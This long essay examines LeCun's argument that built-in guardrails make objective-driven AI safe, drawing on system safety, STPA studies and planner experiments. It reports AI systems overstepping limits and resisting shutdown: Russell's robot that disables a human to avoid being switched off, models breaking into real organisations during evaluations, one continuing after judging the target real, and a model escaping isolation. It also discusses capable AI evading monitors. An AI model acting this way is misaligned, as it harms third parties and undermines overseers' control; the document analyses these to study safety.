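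Some users of STPA add numbers to it. Berger's *STPA Guide*, from the Finnish research centre VTT, offers optional extensions and lists among its subjects the risk priority number, a score that FMEA analysts calculate from how severe, frequent and detectable a failure is. In her slides, Leveson suggests using STPA to improve the likelihood estimates in conventional risk tables. Analysts would use STPA to find the scenarios, and reliability engineers would estimate the likelihood of those for which they have data.

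Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how people keep complex systems working, criticise Leveson on different grounds. According to the software blog Surfing Complexity, Leveson thinks designers have not done their job if safety depends on people improvising, while the resilience researchers think it always will, since every design is incomplete. The blogger finds both views right in their milder forms and traces the disagreement to how far anyone can predict emergent behaviour. Leveson has written that engineers usually can, because they know the design. This is plausible for valves and brake computers but harder to maintain for a world model that learned from data, since nobody specified how it would interpret an orange glove.

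### What has to be controlled

Leveson says that safety is a control problem rather than a reliability problem. LeCun could accept that it is a control problem, because he too answers fears about AI by describing a system that people can control. His planner meets her four conditions for control. Its task and guardrail cost functions give it goals, it acts, it observes through sensors, and it has a model of the world.

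LeCun and Leveson differ over how much of the system has to be under control. LeCun's guardrails apply to one controller, the planner, and premise 4 concerns whether they hold there. Leveson would also constrain the owner, the manufacturer, and whoever can hold the manufacturer to account. LeCun does not reject these outer layers, since he told Ng's audience that an agency should eventually check AI products. But they play no part in his claim that the guardrails make the system safe by construction. In the kitchen example, a planner could satisfy all its guardrails and still cut a gloved hand because the manufacturer had not yet read the injury reports.

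## What guardrails built into an AI guarantee

Premise 4 of the turbojet argument is that the guardrails of objective-driven AI hold by construction. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) calls guardrails "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and concludes that they can make AI systems safe by construction. He made the point more strongly in a reply to Yoshua Bengio, reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). Bengio had argued that advanced AI should be more like a predictive model. LeCun answered that AI should have goals, that designers should make it unable to do anything except fulfil them, and that it "must abide by the safety guardrail constraints".

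### The exact guarantee

A guardrail can be written as a condition g(s, a) ≤ 0, where the designers choose g so that it is positive whenever the state s and the action a break the rule. If a robot must stay half a metre from people, g is 0.5 minus the distance in metres to the nearest person. If the world model predicts the states ŝ(1), ŝ(2) and so on, and the planner treats the guardrail as a hard constraint, any plan that passes its check satisfies

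g(ŝ(t), a(t)) ≤ 0 at every step t.

This is the most that "by construction" can mean, and it is worth having. If the software has no bugs, no user can get the planner to approve a plan that breaks the condition. Fine-tuning a language model provides no comparable guarantee.

The people near the robot care about the actual states, s(1), s(2) and so on, and about every kind of harm. The guarantee can hold while they come to harm, in three ways:

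- **Prediction error.** The world model predicts an empty corridor, and someone is standing in it.
- **Omission.** The guardrail covers collisions, and the robot spills hot coffee on a child without touching her.
- **Exploitation.** The planner searches many possible plans for a cheap one, and settles on a bad plan because the model wrongly rates it as good.

The guardrail may also involve a prediction. The world model describes a state with numbers, none of which is labelled "distance to the nearest person", so designers would probably have to train another network to estimate that distance, and its estimates can be wrong too. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay on LeCun's 2022 paper, notes that the paper calls for guardrail terms but leaves them unspecified. A commenter on the essay doubts that designers can reliably identify something as complex as a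 human being in a world model whose internal description may keep changing.

### Two routes to the coffee

As with the warehouse cart, designers can also write a guardrail as a cost. Suppose a robot fetches coffee and its task cost is the number of seconds it takes. Route A takes 10 seconds, and the world model predicts a 1% chance of hitting someone. Route B takes 25 seconds, with no predicted chance of hitting anyone. The designers add a penalty for hitting someone, which the planner multiplies by the predicted chance.

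| Contact penalty | Chance of contact on A | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% (predicted) | 10 + 10 = 20 | 25 | A |
| 2,000 | 1% (predicted) | 10 + 20 = 30 | 25 | B |
| 1,000 | 5% (true) | 10 + 50 = 60 | 25 | B |

The robot's choice changes when the penalty passes 1,500. A designer who sets it at 1,000 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that hitting someone is as bad as making the owner wait about 17 minutes. The last row shows a different problem, a wrong prediction. If the true chance of contact on route A is 5%, the route really cost 60, so the robot that took it was wrong by its own standard even though the planner did its arithmetic correctly.

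A hard limit removes the trade-off. If the designers forbid any route with a predicted chance of contact above 0.5%, the robot rejects route A. But suppose a route C takes 12 seconds and has a predicted chance of 0.4% and a true chance of 5%. Route C is within the limit, and the robot chooses it over route B because it is faster. On ten trips a day the robot would hit someone about every two days, while its records would contain no violations of the guardrail.

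Constrained reinforcement learning instead limits average risk, by training the system to keep the expected penalty for unsafe events below a set limit. An average limit of 0.5% would let the coffee robot take a 5% risk on one trip in ten if it took none on the others. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, notes that such limits cannot certify individual actions. It also says that shielding, in which a separate checker blocks unsafe actions, gives guarantees that depend on a valid model of how the world behaves and on the checker never being switched off.

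In LeCun's slides, the system handles uncertainty by considering several possible futures and planning for the average or the worst of them. Worst-case planning would reject route C if one of those futures included a collision. It would not help if the model predicted that every plausible future was safe. It might also reject route B, because someone can always step out of a doorway.

### Experiments with safety constraints

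A few researchers have now built small systems of roughly this kind. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, trained a world model of LeCun's JEPA type on logged data from two simulated navigation tasks. A robot had to reach a series of goals, and the episode ended if it touched a hazard. A second network estimated the distance to the nearest hazard. At every step of a plan, the distance left after subtracting a safety margin could shrink by at most 5%.

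Younger compared three planners that used the same world model and imposed this constraint at every step of every plan. In the main comparison, 21% of episodes still ended in a violation with his own planner, and 25% did with each of the two standard ones. The differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations followed a plan that had already failed the constraint in the model, so prediction error was not the main cause. The planners had searched for a safe plan, found none, and carried out the best plan available. Younger's planner must always return a plan, so it heavily penalizes plans that break the constraint instead of ruling them out, even in the situations where the constraint matters most. Younger had no fallback for these steps and suggests adding one. A coffee robot could stop, but a car at speed or an aircraft in flight would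 need a better fallback.

The results were more encouraging for LeCun when the planner found a compliant plan. A violation soon followed about 4 in 10,000 such steps, compared with 3 in 100 when the plan failed the constraint. The robot had an advantage, though, because its sensors measured the distance to hazards directly. A household robot would have to work out from camera images what counts as a hazard.

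Designers can allow for error by widening the margin. On Younger's easier task, increasing it from zero to half a metre cut violations from 57% of episodes to 7%, but the robot also earned much less reward. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, violations fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at half a metre, where the planner often could not find a compliant plan nearby. These figures are rough because they come from 30 episodes per setting, but the pattern makes sense, since a guardrail that is too strict can leave the robot with no permitted action.

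*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) sets the margin from measured errors. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares past predictions with outcomes to calculate a bound on future errors that should hold with a chosen probability. The planner allows for errors of that size in both the world model and the network that checks the constraint. The paper reports better safety and more goals reached than with earlier methods. Its guarantee is stronger than LeCun's because it covers the real system as well as the predicted one. But it is probabilistic, and it depends on the robot meeting situations similar to those in which the errors were measured.

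For the coffee robot, a bound might allow the true risk to be up to five percentage points above the predicted one. Route C would then fail the 0.5% limit, as it should, but so would Route B, and the robot would never leave the kitchen. A useful bound has to be tight on familiar routes and loose only on unfamiliar ones.

A safety margin does not help if the model's description of the world leaves out what the guardrail depends on. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) explains that safe control with a learned world model assumes the model's state includes the safety-critical features, and shows in experiments that control can become unsafe when it does not. This matters for LeCun's design because his world model drops details on purpose. It might drop a wet patch on a kitchen floor along with the texture of the carpet, and a guardrail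 against slipping could not then respond to the patch.

### Searching for the model's mistakes

A planner is more likely to run into its model's mistakes than someone who picks a plan at random, because it looks for plans that the model rates highly. Suppose every quick route to the coffee has a true 5% chance of contact, and the model wrongly rates one such route in a hundred as below the 0.5% limit. A planner that considers one quick route has a 1% chance of accepting a dangerous one. If it considers a hundred, and the model's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous route passes is

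1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63, or 63%.

With a thousand routes it is almost certain. A faster or more thorough search makes the robot more dangerous unless the model also improves.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect. An adversarial example is an input deliberately optimised to fool a neural network, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a tabby cat with 99% confidence. The researchers suspected that planners produce plans of this sort by accident. They tested the cross-entropy method, a common planner that draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, they ran the current plan in a simulator to see whether it worked.

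One task was to move through a door between two rooms. The plans succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In one case the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the simulated agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

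*Safety Implications* suggests that developers of LeCun's architecture could read the system's predictions and check that a plan contains no catastrophic states before the system acts. This is a real advantage over a language model, which has no explicit plan to read. But Tian and colleagues found that scores calculated from the predictions distinguished failed plans from successful ones little better than guessing. The planner had chosen those plans because their predicted futures looked good. In Younger's experiment, however, the model's own check gave good warning of violations. His robot measured distances to hazards and replanned at every step, while the models in the test by Tian and colleagues worked from camera images, and each plan ran to its end. Replanning gives a system a chance to notice that things are going wrong, and LeCun's design includes it.

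Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer which actions would have led to the states a world model predicted. If the inferred actions did not match the planned ones, the planner added a penalty. This check raised success on the two-room task from 39% to 76%, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time on the three world models they repaired. They also traced many of the bad plans on that task to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes another remedy, retraining the world model on the unusual action sequences that the planner proposes.

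LeCun could fairly claim these repairs as examples of the engineering he expects. His slides already listed planning with inaccurate world models as a problem to solve, with the aim of "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space". He told Manyika that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are, so that they can act out of curiosity, trying actions with uncertain outcomes and correcting their models when a prediction is wrong. Infants learn this way that toys fall, but a robot should not learn this way whether a route is safe for people. It would need to do this kind of exploring in a simulator and avoid actions with uncertain outcomes around people.

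### Russell's coffee robot

The best-known argument about omission also involves a robot fetching coffee. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it in a Facebook exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The exchange followed *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), an opinion piece by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, which argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Russell replied that a robot can be dangerous without such a drive.

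Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human would switch the robot off with probability p, the robot can expect 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button however small p is. Russell stressed that nobody had programmed in hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

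LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. He said the warning was a bit like saying that cars without brakes would kill people. In Russell's model he is right. If pressing the button carries a penalty of c, the robot's expected reward from pressing is 1 − c, so it leaves the human alone whenever c is greater than p. A hard constraint against pressing prevents this for any p. LeCun also noted that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, although this would not apply to a machine with a standing task such as running a power grid.

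A harder problem is listing everything that needs a safeguard. Zador objected that killing people would rarely be the robot's best plan, since a powerful enough robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A guardrail against harming people would have allowed the force field. Designers could forbid that as well, but Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to add each one to an objective. The search that finds errors in a world model also finds actions the designers forgot to forbid.

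Bengio, who moderated, thought the dispute was about whether people could handle the gap between what they write and what they want. He was not sure they could, though he thought it reasonable to expect that they eventually would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human survival was at stake.

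### Guardrails as laws

LeCun's broader reply is that people have long written objectives for powerful entities, through laws that govern companies and governments. He considers these entities superhuman in some respects, and his 2024 slides still use "law making" as the model for designing an AI's objectives. He expects machines to be easier to govern than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while lawmakers can only threaten people with punishment.

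The comparison with laws reasonably describes how people would write guardrails, but it does not support the claim that guardrails ensure safety. Laws have loopholes, and courts exist partly to decide cases that lawmakers did not foresee, whereas a planner applies its guardrail exactly as written. Bengio noted in the same exchange that powerful corporations often act legally but immorally. LeCun conceded that the control of corporations and governments occasionally fails, and called this a more immediate threat to human existence than AI.

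His claim that many safeguards can be simple is stronger. The slides place guardrails at every level of planning, from choosing a destination down to moving a limb. A limit on how hard a robot's arm can push needs almost no prediction, so a mistake in the world model can hardly defeat it. The limit could also be built into the motor, where the planner couldn't override it. Low-level guardrails come closest to holding by construction, but they do little about harms that take longer to develop, such as a robot leaving a hot pan where a toddler will find it an hour later.

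LeCun's third reply is that people can revise guardrails. He said in 2019 that designers would be incompetent if they had no way to add new terms against unforeseen behaviour, and he compared the mistakes to come with early jetliners that lost wings. This seems inconsistent with his description of guardrails as immutable, though he may mean that the AI cannot change them but its developers can. His 2022 paper complicates this reading because, according to *Safety Implications*, it includes a module called the configurator that adjusts the cost, possibly by changing the relative weights of its fixed parts. If the configurator halved the coffee robot's contact penalty from 2,000 to 1,000, the robot would go back to route A even though no rule had changed.

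Adding a guardrail is also harder than adding a line to a legal code if the world model has not learned about the harm. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a robot safety filter that users can change while it runs, by giving it an image of what the robot should avoid. The tests used only images like those the world model had seen in training, and the paper leaves unfamiliar constraints as an open problem. Developers who discover a new danger may therefore have to retrain the model before they can write a rule about it.

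LeCun suggested that if AI becomes able to defeat people's attempts to set its objectives, people could use equally powerful AI to set them. He compared this to a training method in which one network produces images and another judges them. Bengio, who helped invent that method, replied that such judges tend to be biased and that optimising against a fixed one does not work. This is another case of exploitation, in which the search exploits errors in the guardrail's judge.

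As an example of revision working, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The two accounts are compatible, since the company corrected its objective only after the system had pursued the old one on a vast scale. That system was reliable in the strict sense, and premise 4, read exactly, attributes the same property to guardrails. An objective-driven AI could obey a constraint in every plan it makes, but if the constraint is the wrong one, the AI will allow the same harm each time until someone changes the constraint.

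## Users, operators and developers as parts of an AI system

The safety of an AI that always follows its guardrails still depends on the people who chose them and on what those people knew about the conditions in which it would be used. A jet engine's safety depends on people too, but its designers know in advance who will use it and where.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply their experience of aircraft software and other critical systems to AI, and ask early on what counts as "the system". Like Leveson, they argue that a claim about a machine's safety means little until someone specifies the machine's surroundings. They note that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. LeCun's turbojet is therefore one of the few aircraft parts that the FAA judges separately,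 probably because an engine does one job in conditions its makers can list.

A general-purpose AI, such as the language model behind a chatbot, does many jobs. A developer trains it, an operator (often another company) deploys it and sets its objectives and guardrails, and users give it tasks.

| | Jet engine | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Thrust, and power for the aircraft's systems | Whatever operators and users ask of it |
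| Users | Pilots trained on the type of aircraft | Often members of the public with no training |
| Operating conditions | Set out and tested before approval | Largely unknown to the developer |

The contrast is weaker for an AI that does only one thing, such as the warehouse cart, because its operator can list the conditions much as an engine maker can. But LeCun expects his design to lead to machines of human-level ability, which would be general-purpose.

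Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the system's surroundings, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements deal with every hazard. In the last three, they specify how the system will work, build it and verify that it meets the requirements, and argue that all this is enough. The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly do the first five steps because it does not know what products other companies will build on the model. Those companies can do them, but verification is difficult for everyone because nobody fully understands how a trained model works. The knowledge needed for a safety analysis is therefore incomplete and split between companies.

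Bloomfield and Rushby also claim that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed at verification, and that the fault has always been in the requirements, as with the single sensor on the 737 MAX. They support this sweeping claim with only that example, but it bears directly on premise 4. A planner that obeys its guardrails by construction has passed verification. If they are right, aviation already does verification well, and the same kind of guarantee for AI would not address faulty requirements, the usual source of accidents.

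### What belongs inside the boundary

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that many AI experts draw the boundary of an AI system too narrowly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters. Dobbe objects that this definition covers only the technical part and leaves out the user. People who leave users and operators out of the system may also overlook safety measures such as training, work rules and bans on particular uses.

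He argues that nobody can ensure safety through the model alone. Fine-tuning may make a model more reliable, but developers cannot call it safe on that basis. One of his examples is facial recognition, which becomes more useful for persecuting people as it becomes more accurate. This example is not decisive, because people can misuse almost any reliable tool, and nobody calls jet engines unsafe because bombers use them. His example of weather forecasts better shows how people and equipment can make up for an unreliable component's errors. Airlines use AI models that sometimes predict the weather wrongly, yet flights remain safe because crews get live measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

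Kroll and colleagues draw the boundary more widely still, to include data collection, software, company review procedures, purchasing, staff incentives and economic forces. An analysis that covered all of this would never end, and they admit that the line between a system and its environment is often movable. Their main point is that a score on a benchmark, a standard test developers use to compare models, describes only a component, even when it measures fairness or safety. They consider such properties necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. They add that this holds even for a very large model that seems to do everything itself, because its apparent simplicity hides many parts, inputs and human decisions.

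They illustrate this with an American model that helped decide which patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have made the same mistake, so testing its accuracy on costs would not have revealed the problem.

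According to Kroll and colleagues, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued in 2023 that AI developers should regard alignment and fine-tuning as descriptions of what a system does, not as safety measures. On her view, a developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests has refined its specification. Someone still has to analyse the hazards to find out whether those are the right requests to refuse.

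### The operator's part

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much can depend on the operator, in this case a government. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that officials had used a system that classified people by risk. The risk scores harmed families through the decisions officials made with them. Dobbe argues that the authorities had no model of what a wrong accusation would do to a family, and that the system lacked safeguards against one. A more reliable classifier would have led to fewer false accusations, but every classifier makes some mistakes, so families also needed a way to contest decisions.

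Objective-driven AI would give operators even more to decide, because they would write objectives and guardrails directly. Suppose a home-care company uses such a system to choose each morning which patients its nurses visit. The developer guarantees that every plan obeys the guardrails. The company sets a penalty of 1 per minute of travel and 60 per postponed visit, and adds a guardrail that no plan may postpone a visit by more than one day.

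One patient lives 90 minutes away. On Monday the planner compares 90 with 60 and postpones her visit to Tuesday, which the guardrail allows. On Tuesday it makes the same comparison and postpones the visit to Wednesday. By the end of the week, no nurse has visited her, although every plan complied with the guardrail.

The company meant the one-day limit to run from the original date, but the planner applies it to each plan separately, as its developer intended. Each organisation could test its own part and find nothing wrong, which makes this a component-interaction accident between two companies. A nurse who knew the patient, or a receptionist who took her call, would probably notice the problem by Tuesday. With LeCun's design, the company could then find the faulty rule and rewrite it, whereas a language model that had picked up a similar habit in training would have no such rule to look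 up.

Operators also decide how much to leave to users, and commercial pressure can push them to leave too much. Dobbe thinks it unrealistic to expect lay users to spot malfunctions that developers can foresee. Kroll and colleagues describe a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends a drug that the patient must not take and the nurse misses the error, the nurse gets the blame. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who absorbs responsibility for a system they barely control.

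### Hazard analyses of AI systems

Several groups have tried STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, on AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, asked whether its steps still work when a system has learned its behaviour from data. They chose three cases:

- a simple statistical model in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies;
- a Canadian project in which an AI learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, without a person approving each dose;
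- image generators that artists use to sketch out videos.

The researchers worked with people involved in each kind of system. For the insulin project, the lead researcher met two of its specialists every month for eight months, and for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. They concluded that STPA's steps apply to AI but need more adapting for some kinds of model than for others. Part of the difficulty comes in the first step, listing the losses, because people disagree about which effects of an image generator count as harm, whereas everyone agrees that an airliner should not crash.

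*RL-STPA* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because the controller is a trained network rather than a part engineers designed. These studies rest largely on analysts' own experience of using the method. They are good evidence that people can apply STPA to AI, but weaker evidence that it finds more than other methods.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined a hypothetical AI agent working inside the company that developed it. He started from a published sketch of an argument that this could be safe, and looked for causes of harm that the sketch had not made explicit. Some were technical, such as a software reset that nobody checked. Others involved people, such as a human reviewer whom the agent might persuade to trust its work, and others were organisational, such as security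 staff without the authority to insist on a shutdown. Developers who tested only the model would probably miss the organisational causes, since these depend on the company's chain of command.

Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. The sketch he compared it with was not meant to be complete, and he had no information from a real company. He recommends a trial and cites one at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But Google was trying to improve the reliability of its services, so the trial provides little evidence about preventing injuries.

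Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, came closer to real companies by using published safety policies, reports and laws to model a typical developer that uses AI agents to write its own code. They analysed this model with STPA and two related methods, one of which, designed for early plans, found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The published material describes monitoring and access controls in some detail but covers who is in charge in much less. It identifies someone who can expand an AI's deployment, but not who can restrict or pause it.

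The researchers stress that companies may well have such people without mentioning them in public. Even so, the finding bears on LeCun's reassurance that people can always shut down the data centre, because a switch is a safeguard only if somebody has the authority to use it and learns in time that they should. They also question a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, given how fast AI agents act. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions before anyone received a warning.

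Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Ladkin found the same weakness in Leveson's method, and it is worse for AI because outsiders can see so little of how developers work.

### The dispute over loss of control

Some researchers use Leveson's framework to study the loss of human control over advanced AI, a fear that LeCun dismisses. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, reason that every accident in her model is a loss of control, so losing control of an AI is one more example. For each part of a simple control loop, including the controller, its model of the process, the sensors and the delays, they listed ways that the characteristics of AI could weaken control. The result is a set of prompts for people who run systems that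 contain AI.

The set covers one simple arrangement in everyday operation. It does not fully address groups of AI agents or systems that improve themselves, and it leaves aside whether an AI has the right goals. LeCun's forecast is about AI of human-level ability or beyond. The researchers say it is an open question whether the set would work for such systems, and that there can be no evidence yet.

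Kroll and colleagues take Leveson's framework in the opposite direction and "reject questions of risk 'from AI,'" whether the AI is seen as a disaster in itself or as a hypothetical future invention. They think such questions distract from the harms that arise when components interact in particular systems today.

The objection to treating AI as a disaster in itself follows from system safety. Barrett and Mylius can accept it because both include the people around the AI in their analyses. The objection to hypothetical inventions follows less easily, because STPA lets analysts list losses that have never happened, and engineers use it on designs that nobody has built. Kroll and colleagues have a better case on practical grounds, since an analyst cannot draw the control structure of a system when nobody knows how it will work.

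Carlucci and colleagues avoid much of this problem by defining loss of control more narrowly. Under their definition, a developer loses control when it can no longer limit, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the developer's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. That could happen with present technology, and a company could check how close it is to that point.

Like LeCun, Kroll and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat AI as an alien technology that makes earlier experience irrelevant. LeCun infers that better engineering will make AI safe, as it did other machines, while Kroll and colleagues infer that AI companies need what other dangerous industries have had to build, including staff whose job is to doubt safety claims and outside rules for cases where safety conflicts with profit. They disagree about which parts of the history of technology made it safe.

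### The misconfigured evaluations

A case from July 2026 shows how organisations can cause harm through an AI that is largely doing what they asked. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that during tests three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

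The tests measured how well the models could break into computers, which Anthropic wants to know before it releases them. Another company, Irregular, supplied the test environment. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have access. Neither company knew, and while searching for their fictional targets, the models reached real ones. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards it puts on released models, to measure what the models could do without them. It accepts that this is safe only when the environment is properly sealed.

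According to Anthropic, either company could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs during them, or reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own models, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day, it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified the three incidents, which involved six runs. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

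Anthropic took about three months to get a reason to stop the tests, and then stopped them in less than a day. In Leveson's terms, the company had a wrong model of the process it was controlling and no feedback to correct it, and it presented that model to the AI as fact.

These were language models, which LeCun has never claimed are controllable, but the misunderstanding did not depend on the type of AI. Suppose an objective-driven system had a guardrail against harming real organisations, and its operator told it that everything it could reach was simulated. Its world model might then predict that a break-in would harm nobody, and the guardrail would allow it.

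Press reports put more of the responsibility on the models. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that they "broke out" of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic in effect disputes this, because the path to the internet was open. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it grants that the line between the two is not sharp. As the developer, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that description. It has also said that it is discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and that METR would have access to all the records.

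Most of the developer's planned changes are to the arrangements around the models, such as closer monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers. The developer also intends to train the models further, because it thought one of them had gone too far, whatever that model believed about its surroundings.

### When the model defeats its surroundings

That last change points to the best reply to Dobbe and Kroll. The same organisational mistake put the three models in similar situations, and they behaved differently. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote in its reasoning in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on each time. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic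 warns that this was not a controlled comparison, and each model was working on a different exercise. Still, the difference resembles the one between the crews who had the same fan blade failure in 1989, except that here the component that made the difference was the AI.

The case that prompted Anthropic's review supports the reply more strongly. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. If a model can do that, it can defeat arrangements that would have contained a weaker one.

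Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a system must compensate for its weak components. Their usual solution is a guard, a simple and thoroughly checked device that blocks dangerous actions. For example, a nuclear reactor's protection system needs only a few measurements, such as pressure and temperature, and no detailed knowledge of the core. They criticise AI companies for relying on adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. For an AI that acts through computers, the nearest equivalent to a pressure gauge is probably a check on its outside connections, which nobody had made in Anthropic's tests.

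A simple formula separates the contributions of the model and the safeguards:

P(harm) = P(the model attempts something harmful) × P(the safeguards miss it, given the attempt).

Suppose that a model attempts something harmful in 1 task in 1,000, and that the safeguards miss 1 attempt in 100. Harm then occurs in 1 task in 100,000. This would fall to 1 in a million if the model attempted harm ten times less often, or if the safeguards missed ten times fewer attempts. If a more capable model attempts harm just as often but gets past the safeguards half the time, harm occurs in 1 task in 2,000. That model would have to attempt harm fifty times less often to bring the rate back to 1 in 100,000.

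Unlike a reactor core, a capable AI might look for gaps in the instruments that monitor it. As its ability to get past safeguards grows, the second probability approaches 1, and safety depends almost entirely on the first. This is a good argument for LeCun's emphasis on building control into the machine, and system-safety researchers can accept it because Leveson's method also covers components.

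The first probability, how often a model attempts something harmful, depends on the model and also on the objectives its operator sets, the tasks its users give it and what both tell it about its situation. Anthropic's models targeted real organisations partly because of what the company had told them to do and to believe.

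## Driverless cars as a test of the argument

Premise 3 of the turbojet argument is that engineers can improve objective-driven AI as they improved jet engines. Nobody has yet built such an AI with anything like human ability, so the nearest test is the driverless car. Driverless cars perceive their surroundings, predict what will happen and plan their movements, and American regulators collect reports of their crashes. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, began in 2009 as a Google project.

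### How a driverless car plans

In the traditional design, the software works out where the surrounding cars, people and lane markings are, then predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds. A planner scores many possible paths for progress, comfort and risk of collision, follows the best one for a fraction of a second, and starts again. LeCun's design uses much the same loop, and a rule about keeping clear of pedestrians can act on the predicted path as a guardrail would. Ivan Vendrov notes in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* that LeCun's 2022 paper repeatedly uses driving as its example.

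A driverless car predicts only seconds ahead, though, and engineers usually choose what it tracks, whereas LeCun wants a world model to learn for itself how to describe the world. He doesn't treat these cars as proof of his design. He has often said that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, while the cars need far more practice.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the industry's move from rule-based driving to large models that learn to drive from data. If such a model turns camera images directly into steering, without searching among predicted futures, there is no step at which a guardrail could reject a plan. Companies publish little about their current planners, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good safety record comes from explicit planning.

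### Automatic emergency braking

LeCun's simpler example of AI that saves lives is automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when it is about to hit something. LeCun and Manyika recount that these systems came to use convolutional neural networks, the image-recognition method that LeCun pioneered. LeCun says that Europe then made the braking systems mandatory and that frontal collisions fell by 40% as a result.

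The study cited for this figure, *Effectiveness of Low Speed Autonomous Emergency Braking in Real-World Rear-End Crashes* (Fildes, Keall and colleagues, 2015), pooled crash records from several countries and found 38% fewer rear-end crashes among cars with low-speed automatic braking than among similar cars without it. That is close to LeCun's number, but it covers only crashes into the vehicle ahead, not head-on crashes or crashes into trees.

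The European requirement cannot have caused the reduction, because it first applied to new models in 2022. The neural networks probably contributed little to it either. By LeCun's own account, carmakers adopted the method after 2013, and many low-speed systems of the time relied on a laser sensor.

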